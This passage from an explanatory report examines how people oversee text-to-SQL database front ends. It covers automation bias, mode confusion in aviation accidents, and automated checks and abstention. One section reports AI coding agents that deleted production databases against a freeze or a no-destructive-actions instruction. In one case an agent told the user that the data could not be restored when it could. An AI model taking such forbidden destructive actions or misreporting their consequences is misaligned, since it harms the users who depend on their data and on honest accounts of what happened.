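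None of these studies reproduces the wholesaler's situation, in which most translations are right and the manager does not know which one is wrong. Researchers could test this by planting a few wrong queries among many correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones people catch. Ipeirotis and Zheng propose such an experiment and consider it the most important one to do next.

### Automation bias

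Psychologists have run experiments of this kind with other machines. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Students with a computer aid that was usually right missed 41% of the events it failed to point out. Students without the aid missed only 3% of those events with the same gauges. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

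There is similar evidence for language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, despite training in how such models fail. The score covers all six cases, so the drop on the three with planted errors was probably about twice as large.

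A manager checking a query result may have less to compare it with than the students, who had reliable gauges, or the doctors, who had the patient's details. If the front end reports that 75 orders were unpaid but doesn't list them, the manager can only compare that number with a rough expectation.

Automation bias probably does not explain all the mistakes that people miss in database work. In the experiment by Ipeirotis and Zheng, people who wrote their own SQL also submitted 26 plausible wrong answers, and they expressed no more doubt about them than people who used the model did. A wrong total that looks reasonable is hard to spot whoever wrote the query. The interface may have made people less careful, or the model's mistakes may have been harder to see than their own, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

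People can also trust the system too little. Ipeirotis and Zheng borrow a distinction from automation research between misuse, which is relying on a machine when it is wrong, and disuse, which is rejecting it when it is right. A manager who distrusts every answer will catch more errors but will also send the accounts department to check dozens of correct ones. After a few weeks of this, the system may be no more useful to the firm than asking a colleague for the figures.

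### How many mistakes get through?

Two numbers determine how many mistakes get past the user. One is the accuracy *a*, the share of requests that the front end translates correctly. The other is the detection rate *d*, the share of wrong translations that someone catches in time. The share of all requests that end in an undetected mistake is

$$u = (1-a)(1-d)$$

With 90% accuracy and 50% detection, *u* is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%. With 95% accuracy and nobody checking, it is 0.05 × 1, which is also 5%.

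| Accuracy | Nobody checks | People catch half | People catch 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 95% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

A firm that replaces a model with 90% accuracy with one that has 95% accuracy gains nothing if its staff used to catch half the mistakes and now stop checking, because undetected mistakes still affect 5% of requests. If staff used to catch 80% of mistakes, they still have to catch 60% of the new model's mistakes to keep the undetected share at 2%. If they caught only 20%, the new model is an improvement even if they stop checking, since the undetected share falls from 8% to 5%.

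Staff can also catch a smaller share of mistakes without becoming less careful. Earlier tests of MAC-SQL suggest that a better model's remaining mistakes are more likely to be silent. Suppose the old model gets 10 requests in 100 wrong, 4 with an error message and 6 silently. Staff notice every error message and a third of the silent mistakes, so they catch 6 mistakes and miss 4. The new model gets 5 in 100 wrong, but on average only 0.5 of those produce an error message. Equally careful staff now catch 2 mistakes and miss 3. Halving the number of mistakes has reduced the number that get through by only a quarter.

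The number of undetected mistakes also depends on how many requests staff make. If the wholesaler's staff make 200 requests a week and 4% end in an undetected mistake, there are 8 such mistakes a week. If the new front end lowers the rate to 3% but is so convenient that staff make 400 requests a week, there are 12. Each answer is more reliable, but the firm has more wrong figures and wrongly changed records to deal with.

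The formula also gives every mistake the same weight, whether it is a wrong count or a wrong cancellation. The wholesaler would learn more by estimating *a* and *d* separately for queries and transactions, and perhaps for large changes too. It could estimate accuracy by having someone in accounts check a random sample of translations against what the users say they meant. Detection is harder to measure because the firm also has to record which wrong translations the users had already caught.

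For a transaction, *d* should include only the mistakes that somebody catches before the commit, not those found later through a customer's complaint. If the front end runs the manager's cancellation immediately and shows `UPDATE 75` only afterwards, its detection rate is zero, even if the manager sees at once that 75 is far too many.

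## What does research on mode confusion explain about these systems?

A manager can approve a correct SQL statement and still cancel the wrong orders. Suppose the wholesaler keeps a test copy of its database for staff to practise on. The manager tries "Cancel last month's unpaid orders" on the copy, reads the SQL and finds nothing wrong. Over lunch, a colleague switches the front end back to the live database. The manager, who thinks it is still connected to the copy, types the same request and cancels 40 real orders. The SQL was the same both times, so comparing it with the request could not have prevented the mistake.

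A mode is a state of a system that determines what a given input will do. The front end is in one mode when it is connected to the live database and in another when it is connected to the copy. Mode confusion means acting on a wrong belief about which mode a system is in. Researchers first studied it in office software and later, in much more detail, in airliners.

### From Caps Lock to the autopilot

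*Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, examines slips, errors in which a person intends the right thing but gets a different result. Caps Lock causes a familiar slip. The small light on the key does little to prevent it because people look at their text, not the keyboard, according to *Modes Are Still Harmful*, a Raskin Center essay on the ideas of the interface designer Jef Raskin. *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarises one of Norman's lessons as being that a system should make its state clear to the user.

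*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a book on human error, describes mode errors as a joint breakdown that requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently in different modes. In the example above, the manager forgot to check which database was connected, and the designer had built a front end that looks the same with both.

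Word processors change mode only when the user makes them. Sarter and Woods (1993) point out in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that autopilots also change mode by themselves, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or its speed becomes unsafe. Pilots therefore need what Sarter and Woods call mode awareness, the ability to follow what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

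One example is a 1990 crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude, probably without realising how close it was. Within that range, the selection also put the autopilot into a mode that held the engines at idle and ignored the altitude limits the crew had programmed. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

### What pilots knew about their own autopilots

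Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the incidents they described are more informative than the percentages. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes the pilot had not commanded. Most often, the pilot had set a rate of climb or descent, and when the speed moved too far from its target, the autopilot switched to another mode, sometimes with a very different rate.

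The researchers also watched crews in training and used the problems they had collected to design an experiment with 20 pilots. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours of experience with this kind of cockpit, and six were finishing their training. Each flew an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers set tasks and asked questions.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse with unusual situations. When asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 left out switching off the automatic throttle. If left on at that speed, it would have pushed the engines back up to take-off power. Only five could recall the height at which the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available. Seven did not know how to leave the approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing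 signals.

Experience did help with one kind of slip. After entering a new target, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. The researchers chose situations that they expected to cause trouble, so these results don't show how often such errors happen on real flights. Still, the experiment shows that people can use a system smoothly for years and have large gaps in their knowledge of it. A manager who asks for sales figures every day and cancels a batch of orders once a month could easily have the same gap.

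*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* lists three ways a person can be confused about a mode: identifying the wrong mode, not understanding how the current mode behaves, and being unable to predict what comes next. Sarter's later review of twenty years of research, *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, names poor feedback and inadequate mental models of the automation among the main causes.

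### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. According to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the captain had told the co-pilot that they would descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the correct rate.

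The pilot could give the autopilot either an angle or a vertical speed. Both used the same knob and the same display window:

| Mode | Digits in the window | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | 3.3 | Descends at 3.3 degrees |
| Vertical speed | 33 | Descends at 3,300 feet per minute |

The rate that belongs to an angle θ depends on the speed over the ground, *v*:

$$\text{rate of descent} = v \tan\theta$$

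At a speed of about 137 knots, or 13,900 feet per minute, a descent angle of 3.3 degrees gives a descent rate of roughly 800 feet per minute, the rate the investigators give for a normal approach.

The window showed the mode's name, but in letters about a third the height of the digits. The button for changing mode was some distance from the knob, and an identical button right next to the knob switched the altitude display to metres. Airbus's general rule was for pilots to check every setting on their main flight display, but that display did not show the chosen angle or vertical speed.

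The investigators could not establish why the descent was so steep. They considered two explanations "quite probable". In one, the captain believed the autopilot was in angle mode, having forgotten to change the mode or pressed the wrong button. In the other, he knew it was in vertical speed mode but set 33, the number from the briefing, from memory. Only the first explanation is mode confusion. The report calls a third explanation, a fault in the control panel, "not very probable" in one passage and "very improbable" in another.

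The question stayed open partly because the flight recorders did not store what the panel displayed. Incidents on other flights made a slip by the crew more likely than a fault in the panel. They suggested that crews made such slips, and failed to notice for some time, about once in 100,000 flying hours. In 1.4 million hours of A320 flights, airlines had found only one panel that changed the pilot's chosen value.

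Short summaries of the accident differ in how much of this doubt they keep. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* states as fact that the crew did not notice which mode was active. *Airbus A320-111*, a page by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, says the wrong mode may have been the cause but that this was not conclusively established.

Whatever the cause, the crew had about a minute to notice that something was wrong. For about the last 40 seconds, the vertical speed indicator was amber and at the end of its scale. With 28 seconds left, the captain saw that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why the speed was rising. Both pilots were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway, and neither had much experience of the A320. The investigators think the captain was almost totally confident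 that the autopilot was doing what he believed he had asked for. This resembles the automation bias in the experiments with students and doctors.

### Searching for disagreements with a program

In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers including John Rushby and Asaf Degani developed a way to search a design for confusing modes, rather than waiting for accidents to reveal them. They described the machine as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and described the user's beliefs about the machine in the same way. A program then looked for any sequence of events after which the user's beliefs no longer matched the machine's state. In related work, Nancy Leveson and her colleagues searched software specifications for features that tend to mislead operators, such as mode changes that nobody commanded.

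Write *m* for the state of the machine, *b* for the state the user believes it is in, and *e* for an event, such as a typed request. Each event changes both, according to the machine's rules δ and the user's rules β:

$$(m, b) \xrightarrow{\;e\;} \big(\delta(m,e),\ \beta(b,e)\big)$$

The program starts from a pair in which *m* and *b* agree, applies every possible event, and repeats this with each new pair until no new ones appear. If it reaches a pair in which *m* and *b* differ, it reports the events that led there.

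Suppose the wholesaler's database also records each customer's country. The manager asks, "Which of last month's orders came from German customers?" and, a few questions later, types "Cancel last month's unpaid orders". The front end sends the model the whole conversation, and the model carries over the filter "only German customers" without mentioning it. Of the 40 unpaid orders, 6 are from German customers. The front end cancels those 6 and leaves 34 open, although the manager meant all 40.

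To search for this problem, let the state be the group of customers that the next request will cover if it doesn't name one. Assume for now that the model always applies a filter it finds in the conversation. Two managers may have different ideas of how this works:

| Event | Front end | Manager A thinks each request stands alone | Manager B thinks filters stay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a new chat | All customers | All customers | All customers |
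| Question about German customers | German only | All customers | German only |
| Request that names no country | No change | No change | No change |
| Software removes the oldest messages to save space | All customers | No change | No change |

For Manager A, the search finds a disagreement after one event. Once A has asked about German customers, the front end will apply the filter to the next request, but A expects it not to. Manager B is safe at first, but if the conversation gets long enough for the software to remove the question about Germany, the filter disappears without B knowing. When B then types the same request, meaning the 6 German orders, the front end cancels 40 orders.

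An obvious repair is to drop all filters before any cancellation. This solves the problem for A but makes it worse for B, who now loses the filter every time. A label next to the text box that reads "German customers only" would help both of them, and the A320 also had a label. The program finds no disagreements if it models a user who reads the label after every event, but the disagreements come back if the user can miss a change in the label.

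The method covers every case in the model. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, contrast this with simulation, which tests only the scenarios that somebody runs. They also consider the human much harder to model than the machine, since engineers design the machine but have to guess at the person. The wholesaler could learn what Managers A and B believe by asking staff what they expect to happen, but another manager may well hold beliefs that match neither.

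The search should also ignore harmless disagreements. If all of last month's unpaid orders came from Germany, A's wrong belief would make no difference that day. A manager's wrong belief about write access is also harmless if the manager only wants to read a sales figure.

### The modes of a database front end

A carried-over filter is one of at least six modes that can change the effect of the manager's request:

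| Mode | Effect on "Cancel last month's unpaid orders" | What the manager can see |
|---|---|---|
| Production or test copy | Cancels real orders or practice ones | Nothing, unless the screen names the database; the reply is the same |
| Read-only or write access | Lists the orders or cancels them | Nothing while asking questions; a refusal when trying to make a change |
| Approval on or off | Waits for a click or runs at once | A confirmation box, or no box |
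| Filters carried over | Covers every customer or only some | A condition in the SQL, if the screen shows it; perhaps an odd count |
| The user's role | Covers every order or only those the user may see | Often nothing; the missing rows simply don't appear |
| Immediate or delayed commit | Takes effect at once or leaves time for a rollback | Nothing in the count of rows, which is the same either way |

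The third column describes a plain front end that shows the request, the reply and perhaps the SQL. Some products show more, and a designer could make all six visible.

Only the carried-over filter normally appears in the SQL statement. The others depend on the connection, the account or the software around the model. The tools in the previous section that explain a query step by step would therefore help users notice the filter, but they would not have shown the manager at the start of this section that the database was live.

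The approval mode is awkward because the user learns too late whether it is on. A manager who thinks approval is on may type a request loosely, expecting to correct it in the confirmation box. If approval is off, no box appears, and the orders are cancelled before the manager notices. The Air Inter crew may have had a similar problem. If the captain pressed the wrong button, the only immediate clue on the mode display was that the change he expected had not appeared.

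Roles can mislead users who have less or more access than they realize. A user with too little access may take Genie's empty response to mean that the data doesn't exist. A manager who has wider access while covering for a colleague may make a request that used to cancel one depot's orders but now cancels both depots' orders.

Modes can also combine. If each of the six had only two settings, the front end would have 64 possible states. Pairing each actual state with each state a user might believe it to be in gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations. A program can check all of them in a moment, while a person testing by hand would probably try a dozen.

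Raskin's preferred remedy for mode confusion was the quasimode, a state that lasts only while the user keeps doing something, such as holding down Shift. The user doesn't forget the state is on because they are holding the key. A front end could come close to this by granting write access for one request and then returning to read-only, so that write access left on from an earlier request cannot affect a later one.

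### Three deleted databases

Three reported incidents offer a partial test of these ideas. In each, a developer was using an AI agent to build or maintain software, which is quite different from a manager cancelling orders. The accounts also come mainly from the people who lost the data. The incidents involve two easily confused kinds of wrong belief about the system's state: the user's and the model's. Here, a model has a wrong belief if its commands would make sense only in a state that the system is not in.

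In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit, a service for building software by chat, had deleted the live database of an app he was developing. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, not a mode that the software enforced. If Lemkin relied on it, he was mistaken about the system's mode. The agent was mistaken too, because it told him that he could not restore the data, and he then restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company would separate development and production databases automatically and was working on a planning-only mode, which would have let the software enforce the freeze.

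The second case, from April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quotes the agent's explanation that it had acted on its own to fix a mismatch in login details and should have asked first. The agent's instructions reportedly prohibited destructive actions without permission.

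Mallett's article is inconsistent about the damage. It quotes Crane as saying that three months of reservations were gone, but also reports that the company recovered its data two days later. Crane may have spoken before the recovery. The article also says in one place that Anthropic operates Cursor and in another that Anthropic's model powers it, and only the second is right.

This was probably not mode confusion. By the agent's own account, it knew that it was deleting a database without permission, so it overstepped its authority rather than misjudging the state of the system. It would count as mode confusion if the agent had mistaken the database for a test copy, but Mallett's article doesn't establish whether it did. On the user's side, the case resembles Replit's. An instruction that an agent can ignore does not put the system into a safe mode, however firmly it is worded.

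The third case fits the idea best. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a July 2026 Reddit post by a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's production database and let it run commands on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. One Prisma command requires a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent entered the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

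As it does with any shadow database, Prisma wiped all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from a set of instructions. Those instructions were out of date and omitted two tables, which disappeared entirely. The site lost its user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It was a personal project, and the developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources.

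Here the developer knew which database was live, and the agent made the mistake. Antipov writes that the agent mistook the production database for a temporary one, but the events he describes are also consistent with the agent having identified the database correctly without recognizing that Prisma empties any database it receives as a shadow. In the terms of *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, the first mistake would be identifying the wrong mode, and the second would be misunderstanding how a mode behaves. A clear name such as "PRODUCTION" in the address might prevent the first mistake but would not prevent the second.

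The agent's own explanation can't settle this, because a language model asked why it ran a command writes a new answer that fits the conversation and may not describe what led to the command. After the Air Inter crash, investigators had data from the flight and still could not choose between two explanations. The wholesaler would learn more from a log of every command, along with the database, role and settings in force at the time, than from the agent's explanation.

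In all three cases, the agent could also make destructive changes to a live database, regardless of what anyone believed. Tighter permissions would have prevented the damage, and separate backups would have limited it. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that clearer displays alone would have helped.

### Where the comparison fails

An A320 in vertical speed mode always treats an entry of 33 as 3,300 feet per minute, so a pilot can learn the rule and a designer can show the mode on a display. Language models are less consistent, which is why Databricks warns that Genie can respond differently to identical prompts.

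The German filter example assumed that the model always applies a filter it finds in the conversation. Suppose instead that it does so nine times out of ten, and that Manager B relies on the filter for a cancellation once a month. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the model drops the filter at least once in a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. B's belief about the system is as good as any simple rule could be, and nothing in the system's state distinguishes the day the filter is dropped from any other day. The search method doesn't help much either, because if the model might do almost anything after a given request, the program will report possible disagreements nearly everywhere, most of them too unlikely to matter.

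In an essay, the Raskin Center compares the effect of a conversation's history to that of a hidden mode, since earlier messages affect what the next one does and the user cannot see how. But it concludes that this is "not quite a mode" in Raskin's original sense, because people still enter text the same way and the change happens in the model.

The wholesaler could find out which kind of problem it has by restoring a test copy to the same starting point twenty times, sending the same conversation each time, and comparing the orders that the front end cancels. If the same wrong orders come up every time, the cause is systematic, perhaps a mode, and a label or a software change may fix it. If the results vary, the manager can't predict what the system is about to do from any label describing its general state, and would need to see the specific change the model has written.

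Some designs turn the second kind of problem into the first. If ordinary software stores the filter and adds it to every query, the filter is a true mode again, and the screen can show its state. In much the same way, a prepared operation gives "unpaid" a set meaning that the screen can show.

Pilots also have more time to catch a mistake than people overseeing database transactions do. The Air Inter crew's instruments showed that something was wrong for about a minute, and checking the right one sooner could have saved them. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and an `UPDATE` on 40 orders takes a small fraction of a second. Aviation's remedies rely heavily on pilots noticing a wrong mode from its effects while they can still correct it, but a manager doesn't have that time when a transaction commits immediately.

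## Can software recognise a doubtful translation before it runs?

A manager has no time to stop an `UPDATE` once it has started, so a warning about a wrong translation has to come before it runs. In tests, software catches most wrong queries, but it usually flags many correct ones too. No checker can catch every mistake, because some can be recognised only from facts that are in neither the request nor the SQL.

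Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared several kinds of check on 800 BIRD questions. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, wrote eight queries for each question, and its most frequent query was right 45% of the time. Each check then scored that query. The table gives each check's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct query higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would get 0.50 and a perfect check 1.00.

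| Basis of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| How many attempts return the same result | 0.61 |
| How many attempts have the same SQL | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o's opinion of the query | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's opinion of the query | 0.78 |
| Both opinions combined | 0.82 |

Knowing that a query ran was no help at all in picking out the right ones.

### Rules about syntax, names and data

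Software can compare SQL with the schema in a fraction of a second, without a language model. The rule-based checker that Shen and colleagues built also searches the SQL for patterns that often accompany mistakes, and queries the data to check what the columns contain. At the wholesaler, such a checker could find that no order has the status "Open". It could also detect a condition that compares order numbers with payment numbers, although the schema links the two tables through `order_id`.

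Rules like these catch only mistakes that someone has described in advance. For example, one statement might cancel only orders with no payment, while another also cancels part-paid orders. Both use real columns, sensible joins and values that exist, so both pass.

Gong and colleagues combined clues from the database with clues from a language model to detect wrong queries. Their system's F1 score was about 26% higher than that of the best method in which a model assessed its own work. The F1 score balances the share of wrong queries caught against the share of warnings that are right.

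### Several attempts by the same model

Another approach is to take the most common result among several attempts, as Zhu and colleagues did with their trained model. The idea is that correct queries return the same result, while wrong ones return different results because their errors differ. The system in *ReToolSQL* makes 16 attempts and first discards any that fail or return nothing. This step can discard correct queries, such as one for last month's unpaid orders when every customer has paid.

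A bigger problem is that the attempts are not independent, because they all start from the same request, schema and notes. If none of these mentions that the accounts department gives customers 30 days to pay, every attempt lacks that fact. Most will fill the gap in the same way, so their agreement shows only which reading the model is most likely to produce.

Voting can make this worse. Suppose "unpaid" has only two possible meanings and the model chooses the wrong one 70% of the time. The majority of five attempts is then wrong 84% of the time, and the majority of fifteen is wrong 95% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes the same effect on difficult science questions.

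Richardson found agreement between a model's attempts least useful on simple queries, where the attempts often all gave the same wrong answer. It was much more useful on queries that needed another query inside them, because the attempts differed when the model had difficulty. The wrong answers that Zhu and Choi traced to ambiguous questions had also been chosen by vote.

Newer models may repeat the same mistake more often when asked a question several times. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on or off, asking each question eight times in each setting. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two of the larger model's wrong answers matched was 30% without reasoning and 49% with it. The chance rose in all ten comparisons. Voting lost little of its usefulness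 overall, because the models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned. The questions were mathematical or multiple-choice, so the effect on SQL could be larger or smaller.

Adding other models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models are more likely to agree on a wrong answer when they choose from a few options than when they can write any SQL, but they could still agree on a wrong reading of a word like "unpaid", which has only a few plausible meanings.

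### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer model receives the request, the schema and the SQL, and judges whether the SQL does what the user asked. Unlike a vote among several generated queries, it can flag a missing condition even if every query left it out.

*NL2SQL-BUGs* tested six models, all now old, on 2,018 queries, of which about half were wrong. The last two columns below apply the rates for three of them to a front end that gets 50 translations in 1,000 wrong:

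| Reviewer | Wrong queries caught | Correct queries rejected | Caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 31% | 43 | 299 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 33% | 43 | 316 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 14% | 34 | 131 |

Most warnings would be false, as with the agent that checked BIRD's gold queries. GPT-4o would catch nine more mistakes than Gemini but raise 168 more false alarms.

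The models were much worse at identifying the fault. GPT-4o identified 67% of the cases in which the SQL left out a condition stated in the question. It identified only 14% of those in which the missing condition was implied, such as a rule to ignore empty values, and 7% of the faults involving `DISTINCT`. A clerk who receives a warning with the wrong reason or no reason still has to find the problem.

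False alarms seem to have become rarer since then. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that a Claude Opus model wrongly flagged no more than 2% of queries across four Spider databases. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged 17% on BIRD's financial database, in some cases because the SQL did not meet an invented requirement, such as first proving that a certain year exists in the data. Adding schema detail eliminated seven of these false alarms, but another 11 remained because they concerned interpretation, which no schema could settle. These rates don't show how many wrong queries the reviewers caught.

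In Richardson's test, giving a reviewer the schema barely changed its AUROC, which stayed at 0.69, but adding BIRD's notes about the subject raised it to 0.72. A page of definitions from the wholesaler's accounts department may therefore help a reviewer more than a full list of columns.

Two reviewers from different companies did better together than either did alone, because their scores were only moderately correlated (0.43). Richardson combined the two sets of scores, using known answers to decide how much weight to give each. This doesn't contradict the result on Colombian law, because those models were answering questions and their answers were combined by majority vote, which ignores how sure each model is.

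A firm can also train its own checker. Richardson trained several on 6,400 labelled queries, and they reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on databases from their training data, as good as the large reviewers. On other databases, their AUROC fell to about 0.66. That weakness might not matter to the wholesaler, which has only one database, but it would have to find thousands of past queries and work out which were right.

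### Comparing meanings

Von Däniken and colleagues had users compare their request with a question written from the SQL alone. A program could attempt the same comparison, and a missing date condition or the wrong column should show up as a difference between the request and the question.

The comparison is harder when the words differ for good reason. Suppose the manager types "unpaid orders" and the SQL is translated back as "orders with no entry in the payments table". The program has to decide whether those mean the same thing, which the first model may have got wrong. If the SQL is instead translated back as "unpaid orders", the two texts match, but the match doesn't show which meaning of "unpaid" the SQL uses.

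Software can also compare two queries without using any English. For some pairs, it can prove that the queries are equivalent, meaning that they return the same result on every database the schema allows. No program can do this for every pair, so practical tools restrict the SQL they accept or, like the one Klopfenstein and colleagues used, search for a small database on which the results differ.

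Such a tool needs a second query to compare with. The wholesaler has no query that it knows to be right, as a benchmark does with its gold query, but it could compare the model's attempts with one another. On a day when no customer has paid in part, the queries for "no payment" and "not paid in full" return the same orders, so a vote based on results counts them as agreeing. An equivalence checker would find that one part-paid order would make their results differ, and the front end could then ask the manager about that case.

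*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 688 pairs of different questions in the Spider benchmark whose gold queries returned identical results on the benchmark's own database. Only three of those pairs still matched on a larger collection of test databases. Even a proof that two translations are equivalent shows only that they share a meaning, which may be the wrong one.

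### When to decline

A check that produces a score still needs a threshold below which the front end declines to answer, which researchers call abstention. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, built that comparison into a test score. On a question that the database can answer, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

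$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p) \cdot c = p(1+c) - c$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 1, the front end should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. This threshold rises to 91% with *c* = 10 and 99% with *c* = 100. When *c* is 10, a system that always answers and is right 85% of the time scores 0.85 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65, which is worse than never answering. The wholesaler might use a low *c* for a stock count that someone will check anyway and a very high one for cancellations.

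The test also includes questions that no SQL on the database can answer, such as a request for a column that doesn't exist. On these, abstaining scores 1 and any answer loses *c* points. If the chance that a question is unanswerable is *u*, abstaining has an expected score of *u* instead of 0, and the threshold rises to (*c* + *u*)/(1 + *c*). For *c* = 10 and *u* = 5%, the threshold is 91.4%, so ignoring *u* makes little difference when few questions are unanswerable.

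In *TrustSQL*, half the questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains scores 0.50. Lee and colleagues tried 14 methods on four datasets. With *c* = 10, only two of the 56 results beat 0.50. One was 0.514, and the other was 0.501, from a system that answered a single question.

One of the simplest methods had GPT-3.5 write five answers and respond only if all five agreed. The next table covers the answerable questions. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores for *c* = 0 and *c* = 10:

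| Dataset | Always answers: right / wrong | Answers if all five agree: right / wrong | Score with *c* = 10, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 81.5% / 18.5% | 34.5% / 3.0% | −1.03, 0.05 |
| University courses | 82.2% / 17.8% | 37.9% / 2.4% | −0.96, 0.14 |
| Hospital records | 82.3% / 17.6% | 49.6% / 2.9% | −0.93, 0.21 |
| Spider | 54.5% / 45.5% | 4.7% / 0.8% | −4.01, −0.03 |

Requiring unanimity removed more than four fifths of the wrong answers on every dataset, but also at least 40% of the right ones. On the first three datasets, 92% to 94% of the remaining answers were right, just over the 91% threshold, so the scores were slightly positive. On Spider, only 86% were right, and the score stayed below zero. The model is old and a current one would lose fewer correct answers, but the wrong answers that remain are those on which all five attempts agree.

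### Is the confidence justified?

The rule works only if the estimates of *p* are accurate. When Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review and revise its own queries and state its confidence, it reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of them, but fewer than half were right. A front end with a 90% threshold would have let nearly all of them through.

Some researchers use the probabilities the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, instead of asking the model. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, judged most of their models' queries by the least certain token. They then fitted a simple statistical model to separate right queries from wrong ones. This caught an average of 80% of the wrong queries across five older systems and four test sets.

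The check also rejected many correct queries. The study reports an average "false discovery rate" of 36%. That term normally means the share of warnings that are false, but the study's tables subtract the figure from accuracy, so here it seems to mean the share of all queries that were correct but rejected. On that reading, the systems answered about 61% of questions correctly before the check and 25% after it.

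The results were much better when the questions resembled those used in training. On hospital records, one model caught 92% of its errors and rejected correct answers to fewer than 9% of all questions. The method was also better at spotting unanswerable questions than wrong SQL for answerable ones, so it would be more likely to stop a request for data the wholesaler doesn't keep than a misreading of "unpaid". Somov and Tutubalina had expected confidence to fall as wrong queries got longer and more complicated, but found no clear relationship.

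*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RTS, a system that intervenes earlier, while the model is still choosing tables and columns. As the model writes out its list of tables, small classifiers read its internal values to detect the first token at which the list goes wrong, a task they were trained to do. When they detect such a token, the system can stop, consult another small model or ask a person a question, such as whether a particular table is relevant.

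On BIRD, the system abstained from choosing tables for 32% of the questions and got 98.9% of the others right. In 13% of all cases it abstained although its choice would have been correct. Consulting the second model cut these unnecessary abstentions to 2%, but accuracy when the system did choose tables fell to 90.8%.

When people answered its questions, RTS chose the right tables for 96.9% of BIRD questions and the right columns for 96.0%. The finished SQL was still right only about 65% of the time, and perfect tables and columns would have raised that to just 66%. The SQL came from small models that are now old, but most of their remaining mistakes were in how they used the right columns, which RTS does not check.

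The people didn't need to know SQL. Ten students who had never used SQL got the tables right 96% of the time and the columns 93%, compared with 98% and 96% for ten who had. But RTS needs the model's internal values, which companies that sell access to a model online generally don't provide.

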